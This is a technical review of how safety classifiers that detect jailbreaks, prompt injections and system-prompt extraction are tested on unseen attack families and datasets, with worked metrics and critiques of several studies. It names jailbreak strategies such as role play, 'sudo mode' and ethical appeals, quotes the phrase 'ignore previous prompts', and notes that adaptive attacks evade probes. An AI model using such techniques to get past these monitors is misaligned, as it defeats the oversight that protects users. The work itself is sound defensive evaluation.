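# Testing harmful-request and prompt-injection classifiers on attack families and datasets they were not trained on

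## Safety classifiers, ways of splitting their data, and how they are scored

A safety classifier is a model that labels an input to a large language model as malicious or benign. Companies run these classifiers alongside chatbots and agents (language models that use tools such as email search or a web browser). If the classifier flags an input, the system refuses the request or removes the flagged text before the language model acts on it. A classifier that is ready to check a language model's inputs or outputs is called a guardrail.

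Developers train safety classifiers on collections of known attacks and ordinary prompts, and often test them on further examples from the same collections. Scores on these in-distribution tests tend to be close to perfect. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a source, attack family or setting absent from training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 public datasets and got near-perfect scores on familiar sources but clearly lower scores on datasets the classifier had not seen. A reported score therefore means little unless the reader knows how the tester split the data and which metric they used.

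### What the classifiers detect

Fomin sorts malicious inputs into four groups. A harmful request asks directly for restricted content, such as how to get firearms illegally. A jailbreak puts such a request inside role play or another framing so that a model trained to refuse it will comply. A prompt injection adds instructions that compete with the application developer's. An extraction attempt tries to make the model reveal hidden text, usually the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

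NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injections by who carries out the attack. A direct injection is carried out by the system's user, while an indirect one comes from a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection.

Studies disagree about which of these count as malicious. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, built a benchmark for injections alone. They label chat messages benign on the grounds that users are unlikely to attack themselves, even if a query is harmful in some other way. The same query would be labeled malicious in a dataset of harmful requests. A classifier trained on one convention will score lower on a dataset that uses the other, partly because the definitions differ.

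Text classifiers, one of the two main kinds of classifier, read the words themselves. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of them as screens for tool outputs. They range from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which is small compared with the models they protect.

A probe reads the language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Fomin's main probe takes the 4,096 activations that the model Llama-3.1-8B produces in its last layer at the end of the user's message. Call them h. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

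score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The language model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their chosen probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the computing resources needed to ask another language model for a verdict, and Google has deployed probes of this type in Gemini. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out a drawback in *SoK*, their survey of guardrails: methods that read internal states generally need a model whose internals are open to the operator, whereas a text classifier works with any model.

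### Three ways of splitting a corpus

Suppose a tester has 1,000 examples from four invented datasets.

| Dataset | Malicious examples | Benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 200 role-play jailbreaks | none |
| Chat | 100 role-play jailbreaks | 300 everyday questions |
| Planted | 100 emails with a planted instruction | none |
| Office | none | 300 ordinary emails |

A random split might set aside a fifth of the examples for testing. About 40 Forum prompts then go into the test set and 160 stay in training, and the other datasets divide in the same proportion. Every kind of example remains in training, so the result shows how well the classifier handles new examples of kinds it has already seen. Features that would be useless on other data can also raise the score. If every Forum prompt begins with the same website header, a classifier that has learned to flag the header will do very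 well on the Forum prompts in the test set. Such a feature is called a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to whether the input is an attack.

A leave-one-family-out split removes one attack family, meaning a group of attacks that share a method, from the training data. The test then measures whether the classifier recognises a method that it wasn't trained on. Holding out role-play jailbreaks, for example, removes 300 prompts from two datasets and leaves only the 100 planted emails as training attacks. Benign examples belong to no attack family, so testers usually draw them from the same pool as the benign training examples. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies this kind of test to attempts to extract a system prompt. Each round excludes one attack family from training and validation, while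 the benign prompts are split 70/20/10 into training, validation and test sets. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms, but the benign test prompts came from the same pool as the benign training prompts.

A leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) split holds out one whole dataset from training, including its benign examples. In Fomin's notation, with datasets D₁ to D_K, the tester trains a classifier on every dataset except D_i and scores it on D_i. Repeating this for each dataset gives K classifiers and K results, and each round of training and testing is called a fold. Across four language models, the probes' overall scores were 8 to 16.5 points lower with LODO than with random folds.

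What LODO takes away depends on what the other datasets contain, and the toy corpus shows how uneven that can be:

- Without Forum, the classifier still sees 100 role-play jailbreaks from Chat. The test is whether it recognises a known method in prompts that someone else collected and formatted.
- Without Chat, it loses those 100 jailbreaks and also every everyday question. All the user prompts left in training are attacks.
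- Without Planted, it loses the whole family of email injections, so on the malicious side this fold is also a leave-one-family-out test.
- Without Office, every email left in training carries a planted instruction. A classifier that has learned "emails are attacks" will flag all 300 ordinary ones.

Neither LODO nor leave-one-family-out is always the stricter test. The Forum fold is easier than holding out all role-play, because another role-play dataset remains in training. The Office fold tests whether the classifier avoids flagging an unfamiliar kind of harmless text, which removing an attack family cannot test.

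### Where the method comes from

Holding out a whole source is standard practice in domain generalisation, which studies how models trained on several domains (hospitals, cameras, drawing styles) perform on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) held out one domain at a time in seven image collections and trained on the rest. One collection, PACS, consists of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ordinary training reached 97.8% accuracy on held-out photographs and 78.0% on held-out cartoons, so even in a controlled setting, accuracy depends heavily on which domain the tester holds out.

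They use "leave-one-domain-out cross-validation" more narrowly, to mean choosing a model's settings by averaging its accuracy over the held-out domains. They note that this assumes the domains are drawn from some wider distribution of domains. People make the same assumption when they average results over held-out attack datasets to predict performance on the next one. The assumption is shaky here, since attack datasets exist because particular groups chose to build them, and Fomin warns that LODO understates the drop in performance to expect in deployment when the datasets share a methodology.

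*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with real differences between training and test data. Each has one split, fixed in advance, rather than rotating which part is held out. A tumour detector was right 93.2% of the time on new tissue slides from its training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from another hospital.

They also caution that unfamiliarity may not explain all of such a gap, since the new data may be harder. In their example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and individual heads are harder to pick out there whatever the training data. To separate the two effects, a tester can keep the test examples fixed and change only the training set. In the toy corpus, a classifier might score 98% on a random split and 80% on the Forum fold. To learn how much of that 18-point gap comes from never having seen Forum, the tester would train a second classifier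 with half of Forum added to the training set, then compare both classifiers on the other half.

### How the results are scored

A classifier gives each input a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an input counts as flagged. Take a small test set with these scores:

- four malicious inputs: 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80
- ten benign inputs: 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.55, 0.90

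Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags. At a threshold of 0.5, it is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the classifier flags, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that it labels correctly, here 11 out of 14, or 79%. Accuracy depends on the proportion of malicious inputs in the set. A classifier that never flags anything would be 71% accurate on this set and 99.6% accurate on a set with 4 attacks among 1,004 inputs.

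AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random malicious input scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. In the example, 4 malicious and 10 benign inputs form 40 pairs. The attack that scored 0.40 outscores eight benign inputs and the other three attacks outscore nine each, so the AUC is 35/40 = 0.875.

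Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is measured at a threshold that keeps false alarms to a level the operator can accept. If one benign input in ten can be flagged, the threshold can be 0.55, and recall is 75%. If none can be flagged, the threshold has to rise to 0.90, and recall drops to zero. A single high-scoring benign input causes this drop, which can't be seen from the AUC of 0.875.

Real detectors can also have a high AUC and miss nearly every attack at the threshold in use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that reads activations on twelve jailbreak families, with thresholds meant to hold false positives to 5%. For one family on Llama-3-8B, the AUC was 0.918 but recall was 0.2%. On Llama-2-7B, recall for the same family was 11.4% at an actual false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%, because the family's scores were bunched just under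 the threshold. AUC can also rank detectors in the wrong order for an operator who needs few false positives. In tests by Jacob and colleagues, Meta's PromptGuard had a higher AUC than its rival InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught fewer injections (12.8% against 20.4%).

Low false-positive rates matter because attacks are rare. If 10,000 inputs include ten attacks, a 1% false-positive rate produces about 100 false alarms, ten times the number of attacks. Even a single false alarm can make an agent fail its task when there is no attack. Liu found that PIGuard, an open text classifier, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a tool output that read only "Password updated." An agent would fail that task if its operator dropped flagged outputs.

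A threshold set to give a fixed false-positive rate on one set of benign data may not give that rate on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false positives on curated instructions, but on real users' chat messages the same detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Many published figures don't account for this difference. Liu chooses each threshold on the same benign examples used for scoring, and says that this favours the detectors. Jacob and colleagues did much the same and later wrote that they should have used separate validation data. Tuning a new threshold for every dataset can also make a classifier look better than it is. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, instead apply one threshold, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%, to all 16 of their benchmarks.

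### Folds with only one class

LODO can produce test sets with only one class, a problem that random splits avoid. All of Forum's examples are malicious, so holding it out leaves no benign inputs on which to measure false positives. Accuracy then equals recall, and a classifier that flags everything scores 100%. Office's examples are all benign, so holding it out measures only the false-positive rate. Accuracy is then one minus that rate, and a classifier that flags nothing scores 100%.

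Neither fold has an AUC, because AUC is computed over pairs of one malicious and one benign input, and 200 malicious inputs with no benign ones form no pairs. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate cannot be computed either, unless the tester takes a threshold from other data. Jacob and colleagues had to do this for their chat data, which is entirely benign. They set thresholds on the part of the benchmark that contains both classes, then counted false positives on the chats.

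Single-class datasets are common in this field. Fomin merges two of the 18 datasets for the LODO test, which leaves 17 folds, of which six are all malicious and five all benign. The probe's accuracy of 98.9% on InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, means that it caught 98.9% of the attacks, while its accuracy of 98.0% on OpenOrca, a set of ordinary instructions, means that it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts. To get a single figure for the whole corpus, a tester must either average these different measures, weighting each example or each dataset equally, or pool the scores from all folds and compute one AUC. The pooled AUC compares scores from different classifiers, one per fold, as though a score of 0.7 meant the same thing in each.

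### Fixed shifts and attackers who adapt

Every split described so far tests a classifier on a fixed set of attacks that were written without reference to that classifier. An attacker who studies the classifier and adapts to it poses a different problem, and Fomin states that LODO does not measure resistance to such an attacker. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise limit their study to published jailbreaks from an attacker who does not adapt.

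A classifier can handle unfamiliar inputs well and still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Kramár and colleagues successfully redesigned their probes to handle inputs far longer than those in the training data, but report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. A good held-out score is thus weak evidence of safety against a determined attacker. Liu treats detection rates on fixed attacks as upper bounds, since an attacker who targets a specific detector would push them lower, so a bad score is more informative than a good one.

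## Holding out one attack family at a time

Researchers who hold out attack families have reached opposite results. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, removed five jailbreak strategies from training one at a time, and their classifier still caught at least 92% of the prompts that used each one. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, ran a similar test with ten attacks, and their probes often did worse than guessing. The prompt-leakage detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* caught 99.98% of attacks from unseen families. Much of the gap comes from differences between the tests rather than the classifiers, including what each classifier was trained to predict.

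### Five jailbreak strategies

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a text model with 110 million parameters, to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. On random splits, it had an AUC of 0.997 and missed 1.7% of jailbreaks, averaged over 30 runs. They then sorted the jailbreaks by rhetorical strategy, using a scheme of 15 strategies in four groups. Only five strategies had enough examples to test. To imitate the arrival of a new kind of jailbreak, they removed each of these five in turn, trained on all the other jailbreaks, and tested on the removed strategy.

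| Held-out strategy | Group | Hand-labelled prompts | AUC | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Pretending | 112 | 0.99 | 4% |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 38 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Simulate jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 34 | 0.99 | 4% |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 22 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Ethical appeal | Ethical appeal | 10 | 0.99 | 8% |

In a "superior model" prompt, the attacker tells the language model to act as a more powerful system. In a "sudo mode" prompt, the attacker claims to switch on an unrestricted administrator mode. In an ethical appeal, the attacker argues that breaking the rules is the moral thing to do.

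Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more a jailbreak's strategy differs from the others, the less likely a classifier is to detect it. Their evidence is mainly the 8% figure, and the paper does not report how many test prompts it is based on. It can't come from the ten hand-labelled ethical appeals alone, because each miss among ten prompts adds 10 percentage points. It could reflect one miss among 12 or 13 prompts, or 8 among 100. If there were only 12 or 13 prompts, one more or one fewer miss would have moved the result to about 16% or to zero, and any confidence interval would be very wide. The paper gives the spread across repeated runs for the random splits but not for these folds.

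### Ten attacks on five models

Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests. The methods include leetspeak, which swaps letters for digits, and prefix injection, which tells the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase. They ran the prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and an automated grader judged whether each model had complied. Their probes use the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict the grader's verdict before the model writes anything.

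When training and test data both contained all the attack methods, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The team then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Mean accuracy on the unseen attack was typically under 70%, and individual results often fell below chance. Linear probes and small neural networks both had this problem. The exception was Ministral-8B, a model without explicit safety training, on which every type of probe did consistently better.

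Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that different jailbreaks work through different features of a model's activations, though they acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not find. Part of the drop could instead arise because success depends heavily on the attack method. On Ministral, the median attack worked 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%, so a probe can do well on a random split partly by recognising the method. This doesn't help on a held-out fold, where every prompt uses the same unfamiliar method and the probe has to distinguish which of the 300 requests will succeed. If the unfamiliar method resembles one that usually failed in training, the probe will predict failure for prompts that succeed, and its accuracy can even drop below 50%.

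Some of these folds also contain few successful attacks. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack succeeded on 14% of the 300 requests, or about 42, so each of the other nine succeeded on at most that many.

### Recognising an attack and predicting its success

Every prompt in Kirch and colleagues' data is an attempted jailbreak, and their probe has to separate the attempts that work from those that fail. A role-play jailbreak that Llama refuses is a negative example for this probe, but it would be a positive example for a classifier like BERT in the previous test. The low accuracies are therefore weak evidence of whether a safety classifier would recognise a new attack.

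Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained separate probes for the two questions on the same kind of input. Their probes use attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of the current one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. For each head, they compute the developer's share of the attention:

ρ = attention to the developer's instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

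An "existence" probe uses these ratios to predict whether the data contains an injected instruction. A "breach" probe, trained only on attacks, predicts whether the model will follow an injected instruction. The two labels often differ. In a sentiment-classification task, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 injections under one of the weaker instruction templates and all 500 under the two strongest. The probes also rely on largely different attention heads. For Qwen3-8B, the existence probe gives weight to about 10 per task and the breach probe typically to 100–300.

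To test whether the existence probe works on other attacks, Qin and colleagues trained it on one of six injection types and tested it on all six. This is a harder test than leaving one type out, because the probe trains on one type instead of five. The AUC was 1.000 for every pair of training and test types, in each of four combinations of task and instruction template. The probe therefore recognised unfamiliar injections easily in this setting, where predicting whether an injection will succeed is a separate and apparently more complicated problem. The attacks, models and features all differ from those of Kirch and colleagues, so the comparison supports the explanation but does not prove it.

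But a test on which everything scores 1.000 can't show much about what makes transfer hard. An older attention-based injection detector also scored 1.000 on all six models in the study, and Qin and colleagues call the detection task essentially trivial for their method. Training on a mixture of attack types did give the lowest log-loss, which penalises confident wrong answers, so variety improved the probabilities even though the ranking was already perfect.

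### Where one family ends and the next begins

The prompts have no natural family boundaries, so each study defines its own. Hawkins and colleagues divide the prompts by rhetorical strategy, Kirch and colleagues by attack method, and the prompt-leakage paper by the published tool that generated them. The choice affects how much the remaining training data resembles the test data.

Three of the five strategies that Hawkins and colleagues held out belong to the same group, privilege escalation. When they removed "superior model" prompts, the classifier still trained on "sudo mode" and "simulate jailbreaking" prompts, and they say that these related prompts helped it. The paper's list of strategies even gives "superior model" and "simulate jailbreaking" the same definition, word for word. Holding out the whole group would be a better test of how the classifier handles new kinds of attack. The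 same problem arises when a tester removes one dataset but leaves others of the same category in training.

A single prompt can also belong to several families, and the labelling scheme of Hawkins and colleagues allows for this. For example, a prompt could ask the model to play a character who argues that censorship is immoral. Holding out all ethical appeals removes that prompt from training but leaves many other role-play prompts in. The classifier could then detect the held-out prompt by its role play, and the result would count as success on an unseen strategy.

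Hawkins and colleagues used BERT classifiers to assign most of the family labels. They trained one classifier for each strategy on the hand-labelled prompts. The hand-labelled counts add up to 272, while the data contains 1,483 jailbreaks before augmentation. They report accuracy above 80% for all labels, but this is weak evidence that a classifier can recognise a rare strategy. If the 272 labels belonged to 272 different prompts, a classifier that never chose "ethical appeal" would be 96% accurate on that label.

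Labelling errors tend to make the held-out test easier. An ethical appeal that the labeller misses stays in the training set, so the classifier trains on the strategy that was meant to be held out. A role-play prompt mislabelled as an ethical appeal moves into the test set, where the classifier can recognise it from the other role play it trained on. The labeller had only ten examples of ethical appeals to learn from, so this fold is probably the most vulnerable to these errors.

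The prompt-leakage folds have clear boundaries, because each family is the output of one attack tool. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* covers four of them:

- The attack of Zhang and colleagues paraphrases requests for the system prompt.
- PLeak searches for effective queries by optimisation.
- PromptFuzz mutates existing prompts.
- LeakAgent uses an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

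The detector, AdvGuard, links each query in a session to the most similar earlier one, then gives a neural network the strengths of those links and the shape of the resulting graph, but not the words of the queries. An attacker who tries many variations of a request leaves a large cluster of similar queries, whichever tool generated them. Detecting a new attack family depends on that pattern carrying over, and the tools are likely to share it even though a human reader would see them as different methods.

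Each fold's test set had about 2,000 graphs, half of them attacks. AdvGuard caught 99.9% of the PLeak graphs and all the attack graphs from the other three families, so its mean recall of 99.98% is roughly one miss in 4,000 attacks. The main experiments held out no family, yet gave worse results. Attack queries made up a tenth of a shuffled stream, recall ranged from 91.1% to 100%, and false-positive rates reached 3.4%. The held-out scores are probably higher because sorting ready-made graphs, in equal numbers of each class, is easier than finding attacks in mixed traffic, not because unfamiliar attacks are easier to catch. They show that the pattern transfers between these four families, but not how well AdvGuard would detect a fifth in ordinary use.

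### Familiar benign text

Hawkins and colleagues took all 13,735 of their benign prompts from one published collection, which also supplied 1,405 of their 1,483 jailbreaks. The other 78 jailbreaks came from a source with no benign prompts. Whichever jailbreak strategy they held out, the benign data changed little, and the training and test sets both drew their benign prompts from that collection. The classifier might succeed by learning what those prompts look like and flagging anything else.

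On random splits, a classifier that uses only which words a prompt contains, weighted by how distinctive they are, reached an AUC of 0.987. Hawkins and colleagues also extracted keywords and found that jailbreaks, unlike ordinary prompts, tend to mention OpenAI. Another frequent keyword was "DAN", the name of a well-known jailbreak character. Words like these can appear in any of the five strategies, so holding out one strategy still leaves them in the training data. These words are partly legitimate evidence, since a prompt that argues with OpenAI's policies may well be a jailbreak. But a new attack that never mentions OpenAI would be a harder test than any of the five folds. The team ran only BERT on those folds, because it had done best on the random splits. Running the word-based classifier on them too would have shown how much of BERT's 0.99 requires more than vocabulary.

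Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, changed more between training and test. Their detector, TaskTracker, looks for indirect prompt injections. It records a language model's activations after the user's request, records them again after the model has also read the retrieved text, and subtracts:

change = activations after request and text − activations after request alone

A linear probe then classifies the change as clean or poisoned. The poisoned training examples are paragraphs from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, with a harmless instruction inserted, such as a trivia question. In the test set, the inserted text includes harmful questions, coding tasks and ready-made jailbreaks, often after phrases like "ignore previous prompts". The training data contains no jailbreaks, malicious requests or phrases of this kind. With a suitable layer, the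 probe's AUC was at least 0.99 on all six language models.

This holds out every type of malicious instruction at once, rather than one family of five, but it is less strict than it sounds because the task stays the same. In both training and test, a poisoned passage has an instruction inserted into it and a clean one does not. Abdelnabi and colleagues chose this deliberately because they regard any instruction in retrieved text as a security problem, whether or not it is harmful. Under that definition a jailbreak is one more instruction, and the high AUC shows that the probe responds to instructions it has not seen before.

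The benign text is less novel. Some of it comes from SQuAD's development set, and the training data used a different part of SQuAD. The rest comes from HotpotQA, another question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. Inserting an instruction makes a passage longer, so Abdelnabi and colleagues included HotpotQA passages, which usually run to several paragraphs, to check that the probe was not reacting to length.

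To make the benign examples harder, they also rewrote clean passages to include questions as a natural part of the text, such as "you may be wondering what the capital of France is", and compared them with passages that told the model to answer the same questions. On the smallest model, Phi-3 3.8B, probes on the two shallowest layers tested had AUCs of 0.62 and 0.58, but probes on the three deeper layers stayed at 0.99 or above. The deeper layers evidently encode more than whether the text contains a question.

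TaskTracker's AUC did fall on a private collection of about 13,000 examples, which includes documents of more than 10,000 tokens, several languages, unusual encodings, synthetic emails, tool use, and clean text made up of code or symbols. With Phi-3 14B, it fell from 0.996 on the original test set to 0.934 on the private one, which means the chance that a random clean example outscores a random poisoned one rose from 0.4% to 6.6%. The AUC of Meta's Prompt Guard, a text classifier, fell from 0.974 to 0.728. Retraining TaskTracker on the private collection raised its AUC to 0.989.

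The private collection has both subtler injections and more unusual documents, so the experiment doesn't show which lowered TaskTracker's performance. Still, TaskTracker performed well on jailbreaks it hadn't been trained on when they were embedded in Wikipedia paragraphs, and worse when the paragraphs changed too. Holding out an attack family while keeping the benign text familiar would not have revealed this drop.

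### Refitting only the threshold

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, left out attack families from a detector that has no trained weights. It targets adversarial suffixes, strings that an algorithm appends to a harmful request to get past the model's refusal. At each token of the user's prompt, the detector takes the entropy of the language model's next-token prediction, meaning how uncertain the model is about what comes next. It then compares this with the entropies over the system prompt. With Z for the standardised difference, it keeps a running total:

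Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The total grows when uncertainty stays high for many tokens and falls back towards zero otherwise. The constant k sets how large a rise the detector ignores. A prompt's score is the highest value that W reaches, and the detector flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. In the hold-out test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold using benign prompts and all but one attack family, then tested it on the remaining family and benign prompts.

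They report F1, which combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

F1 ranged from 0.81 to 0.86 across six language models with ordinary cross-validation at a sensitive setting (k = −0.5). When one attack family was left out of training, F1 averaged about 0.5, but the mean AUC was between 0.87 and 0.90, about the same as with ordinary cross-validation.

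Part of the drop in F1 comes from having fewer attacks in each test, rather than from a threshold that fails on new attacks. The full benchmark has 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts, but a single family has between 100 and 312 attacks. Suppose a detector always catches 80% of attacks and flags 15% of benign prompts. Its F1 is 0.82 on the full benchmark, 0.63 on a family of 200 attacks with all 1,012 benign prompts, and 0.48 on a family of 100. F1 falls because the same 152 false alarms lower precision more when there are fewer attacks to catch.

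The steady AUC doesn't show successful transfer either. The scoring formula has no trained parts, so a family's scores are the same whether or not the tester leaves it out. Only the threshold can change, and AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Measuring how well the threshold transfers requires the recall and false-positive rate for each held-out family, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not report alongside F1. A detector with an AUC near 0.9 can still fail badly, as the jailbreak detector tested by Tehabsim and colleagues did.

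Leaving families out affected which detector looked better. At the standard setting (k = 0), the entropy detector matched or beat the best perplexity-based baseline on F1 for all six models in ordinary cross-validation. In the hold-out test, the baseline was level or ahead by 0.01 to 0.02. But Alshaalan and Rodrigues gave the baseline an advantage by letting it use its best window size on each fold, so this result is closer to a tie than a reversal.

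### How to build a family hold-out

These studies suggest a procedure that makes a family hold-out easier to interpret:

1. Decide what the classifier should predict. Whether an input is an attack and whether the attack will succeed are different labels, and results for one do not carry over to the other.

2. Define the families before looking at any scores, and write down what would place a prompt in each. Families should differ in ways that the classifier can observe. For a detector that sees only the similarity between queries, four tools that all send streams of similar queries may amount to one family.

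3. Have people label every prompt in the test folds, even if a classifier labels the rest. A prompt that combines two methods should carry both labels. Report results separately for prompts whose other method remains in training.

4. Put siblings together and remove the whole group. For the jailbreaks of Hawkins and colleagues, this would mean one fold for all of privilege escalation. Search the remaining training data for near copies of test prompts, and keep paraphrases with their originals. Hawkins and colleagues created extra examples by translating prompts into Spanish and back and then replacing words with synonyms. A machine labeller could assign such a copy to a different family from its original.

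5. Hold out benign text as well. It should come from a source absent from training and look as much like the held-out attacks as possible: ordinary emails for email injections, or sincere questions about ethics for ethical appeals. Test on familiar benign text too, since the two false-positive rates together show whether unfamiliar harmless text is part of the problem. A stricter design would also hold out the harmful requests themselves, because Kirch and colleagues, for example, used the same 300 under every attack.

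6. Choose the threshold on validation data from the training families and sources, then leave it alone. Report recall and the false-positive rate at that threshold as well as the AUC. If F1 is needed for comparison, keep the ratio of attacks to benign prompts the same in every test.

7. Add two controls. A simple classifier based on words shows how much of the result vocabulary can explain. The other control is the comparison described in the previous section, here with part of the held-out family put back into training.

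8. Report counts for each fold: attacks, benign prompts, misses, false alarms, and how many family labels came from people. "One of 12 missed" and "80 of 1,000 missed" both round to 8%, but only the second would be good evidence that ethical appeals are harder to catch.

Holding out benign text from the same setting as the attack family can change the attack method and the type of text together, as happens in the toy corpus from the previous section. Holding out role play removes all 200 Forum prompts and 100 of the Chat prompts, and holding out benign text from the same setting removes the 300 everyday questions in Chat. The classifier then trains only on emails, 100 with a planted instruction and 300 without, and is tested only on chat prompts. Both classes are present in training and in testing, so the tester can measure recall, false positives and AUC, but can't tell which change caused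 a low score. To change one without the other, the tester would need role play inside emails or planted instructions in some other kind of document, and the four datasets contain neither.

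## Holding out each of 18 datasets in turn

A leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test removes a whole dataset from training, including its benign text. Fomin ran one on 18 public datasets. For datasets with their own test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when the probe had not trained on that dataset.

Fomin presented the study at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and has since revised it. In the abstract that the conference lists, Fomin gave a single overall gap of 8.4 points. The revised paper includes separate gaps for four language models and partial results for a fifth.

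### The datasets and the folds

The corpus has about 105,000 examples, of which 47% are malicious. The probe uses activations from Llama-3.1-8B, and the table gives its accuracy on each dataset when that dataset was held out of training. For datasets with only one class, accuracy is recall if all the examples are malicious and one minus the false-positive rate if all are benign.

| Dataset | Contents | Examples | Malicious | Accuracy when held out |
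|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | 100% | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 400 | 100% | 42.8% |
| WildJailbreak | Role-play and similar jailbreaks | 2,210 | 91% | 78.6% |
| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 1,034 | 100% | 55.8% |
| BIPIA | Instructions planted in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% | 63.1% |
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in tool outputs | 1,054 | 100% | 98.9% |
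| LLMail | Instructions planted in emails | 9,998 | 100% | 71.4% |
| Mosscap, with Gandalf | Attempts to extract a password | 10,114 | 100% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Mixed attacks and benign prompts | 10,000 | 50% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Mixed attacks and benign prompts | 5,000 | 40% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | Mixed attacks and benign prompts | 8,236 | 30% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Mixed attacks and benign prompts | 546 | 37% | 77.7% |
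| Enron | Office emails | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 9,997 | 0% | 98.0% |
| Dolly | Instructions | 10,000 | 0% | 99.6% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied user prompts | 9,924 | 0% | 92.4% |
| SoftAge | Varied user prompts | 1,001 | 0% | 95.1% |

Fomin capped most datasets at about 10,000 examples to limit the work of running each example through a language model and recording its activations. Fomin took 15,000 from BIPIA to cover emails, code and tables. Mosscap contains 224,000 password-extraction attempts, more than twice as many examples as the whole capped corpus. Even with the cap, BIPIA is more than 37 times the size of HarmBench.

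Fomin merged Gandalf, which has 114 examples, with Mosscap, leaving 17 folds. The two datasets' prompts have the same goal and share a system prompt that tells the model to guard a secret password. If Gandalf had been held out alone, the probe would have trained on 10,000 closely related examples from Mosscap.

The main classifier is the linear probe described in the first section, which Fomin trains by logistic regression, with weights that balance the two classes. The result for each fold is

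LODOᵢ = metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the probe trained on every dataset except Dᵢ. In the AdvBench fold, for example, the probe trains on the other 104,514 examples and then scores AdvBench's 520 prompts. It gives about 472 of them a score above 0.5, so recall is 90.8%. Fomin keeps the threshold at 0.5 in every fold.

The comparison is ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which splits the whole corpus at random and tests on a fifth of it at a time.

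### How far the scores fall

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points, so one of the three figures in that row must be slightly off. Either way, the four models score about the same under cross-validation, but the two Qwen models score well below the others under LODO.

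A much larger language model helped only a little. Accuracy over all held-out examples was 83.0% on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 81.8% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The larger model's LODO AUC was 0.910. Fomin did not run cross-validation on it because of the cost, so the gap between its cross-validation and LODO results was not measured. A small neural network trained on the 8B model's activations reached 80.1% accuracy, slightly worse than the linear probe.

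These AUCs are pooled over all the folds, and some of the gap could come from comparing the scores of 17 separately trained probes. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids that problem. Six of the datasets come with an official test set, which Fomin used to measure accuracy when the probe had trained on the same source:

| Dataset | Source in training | Source held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
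| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
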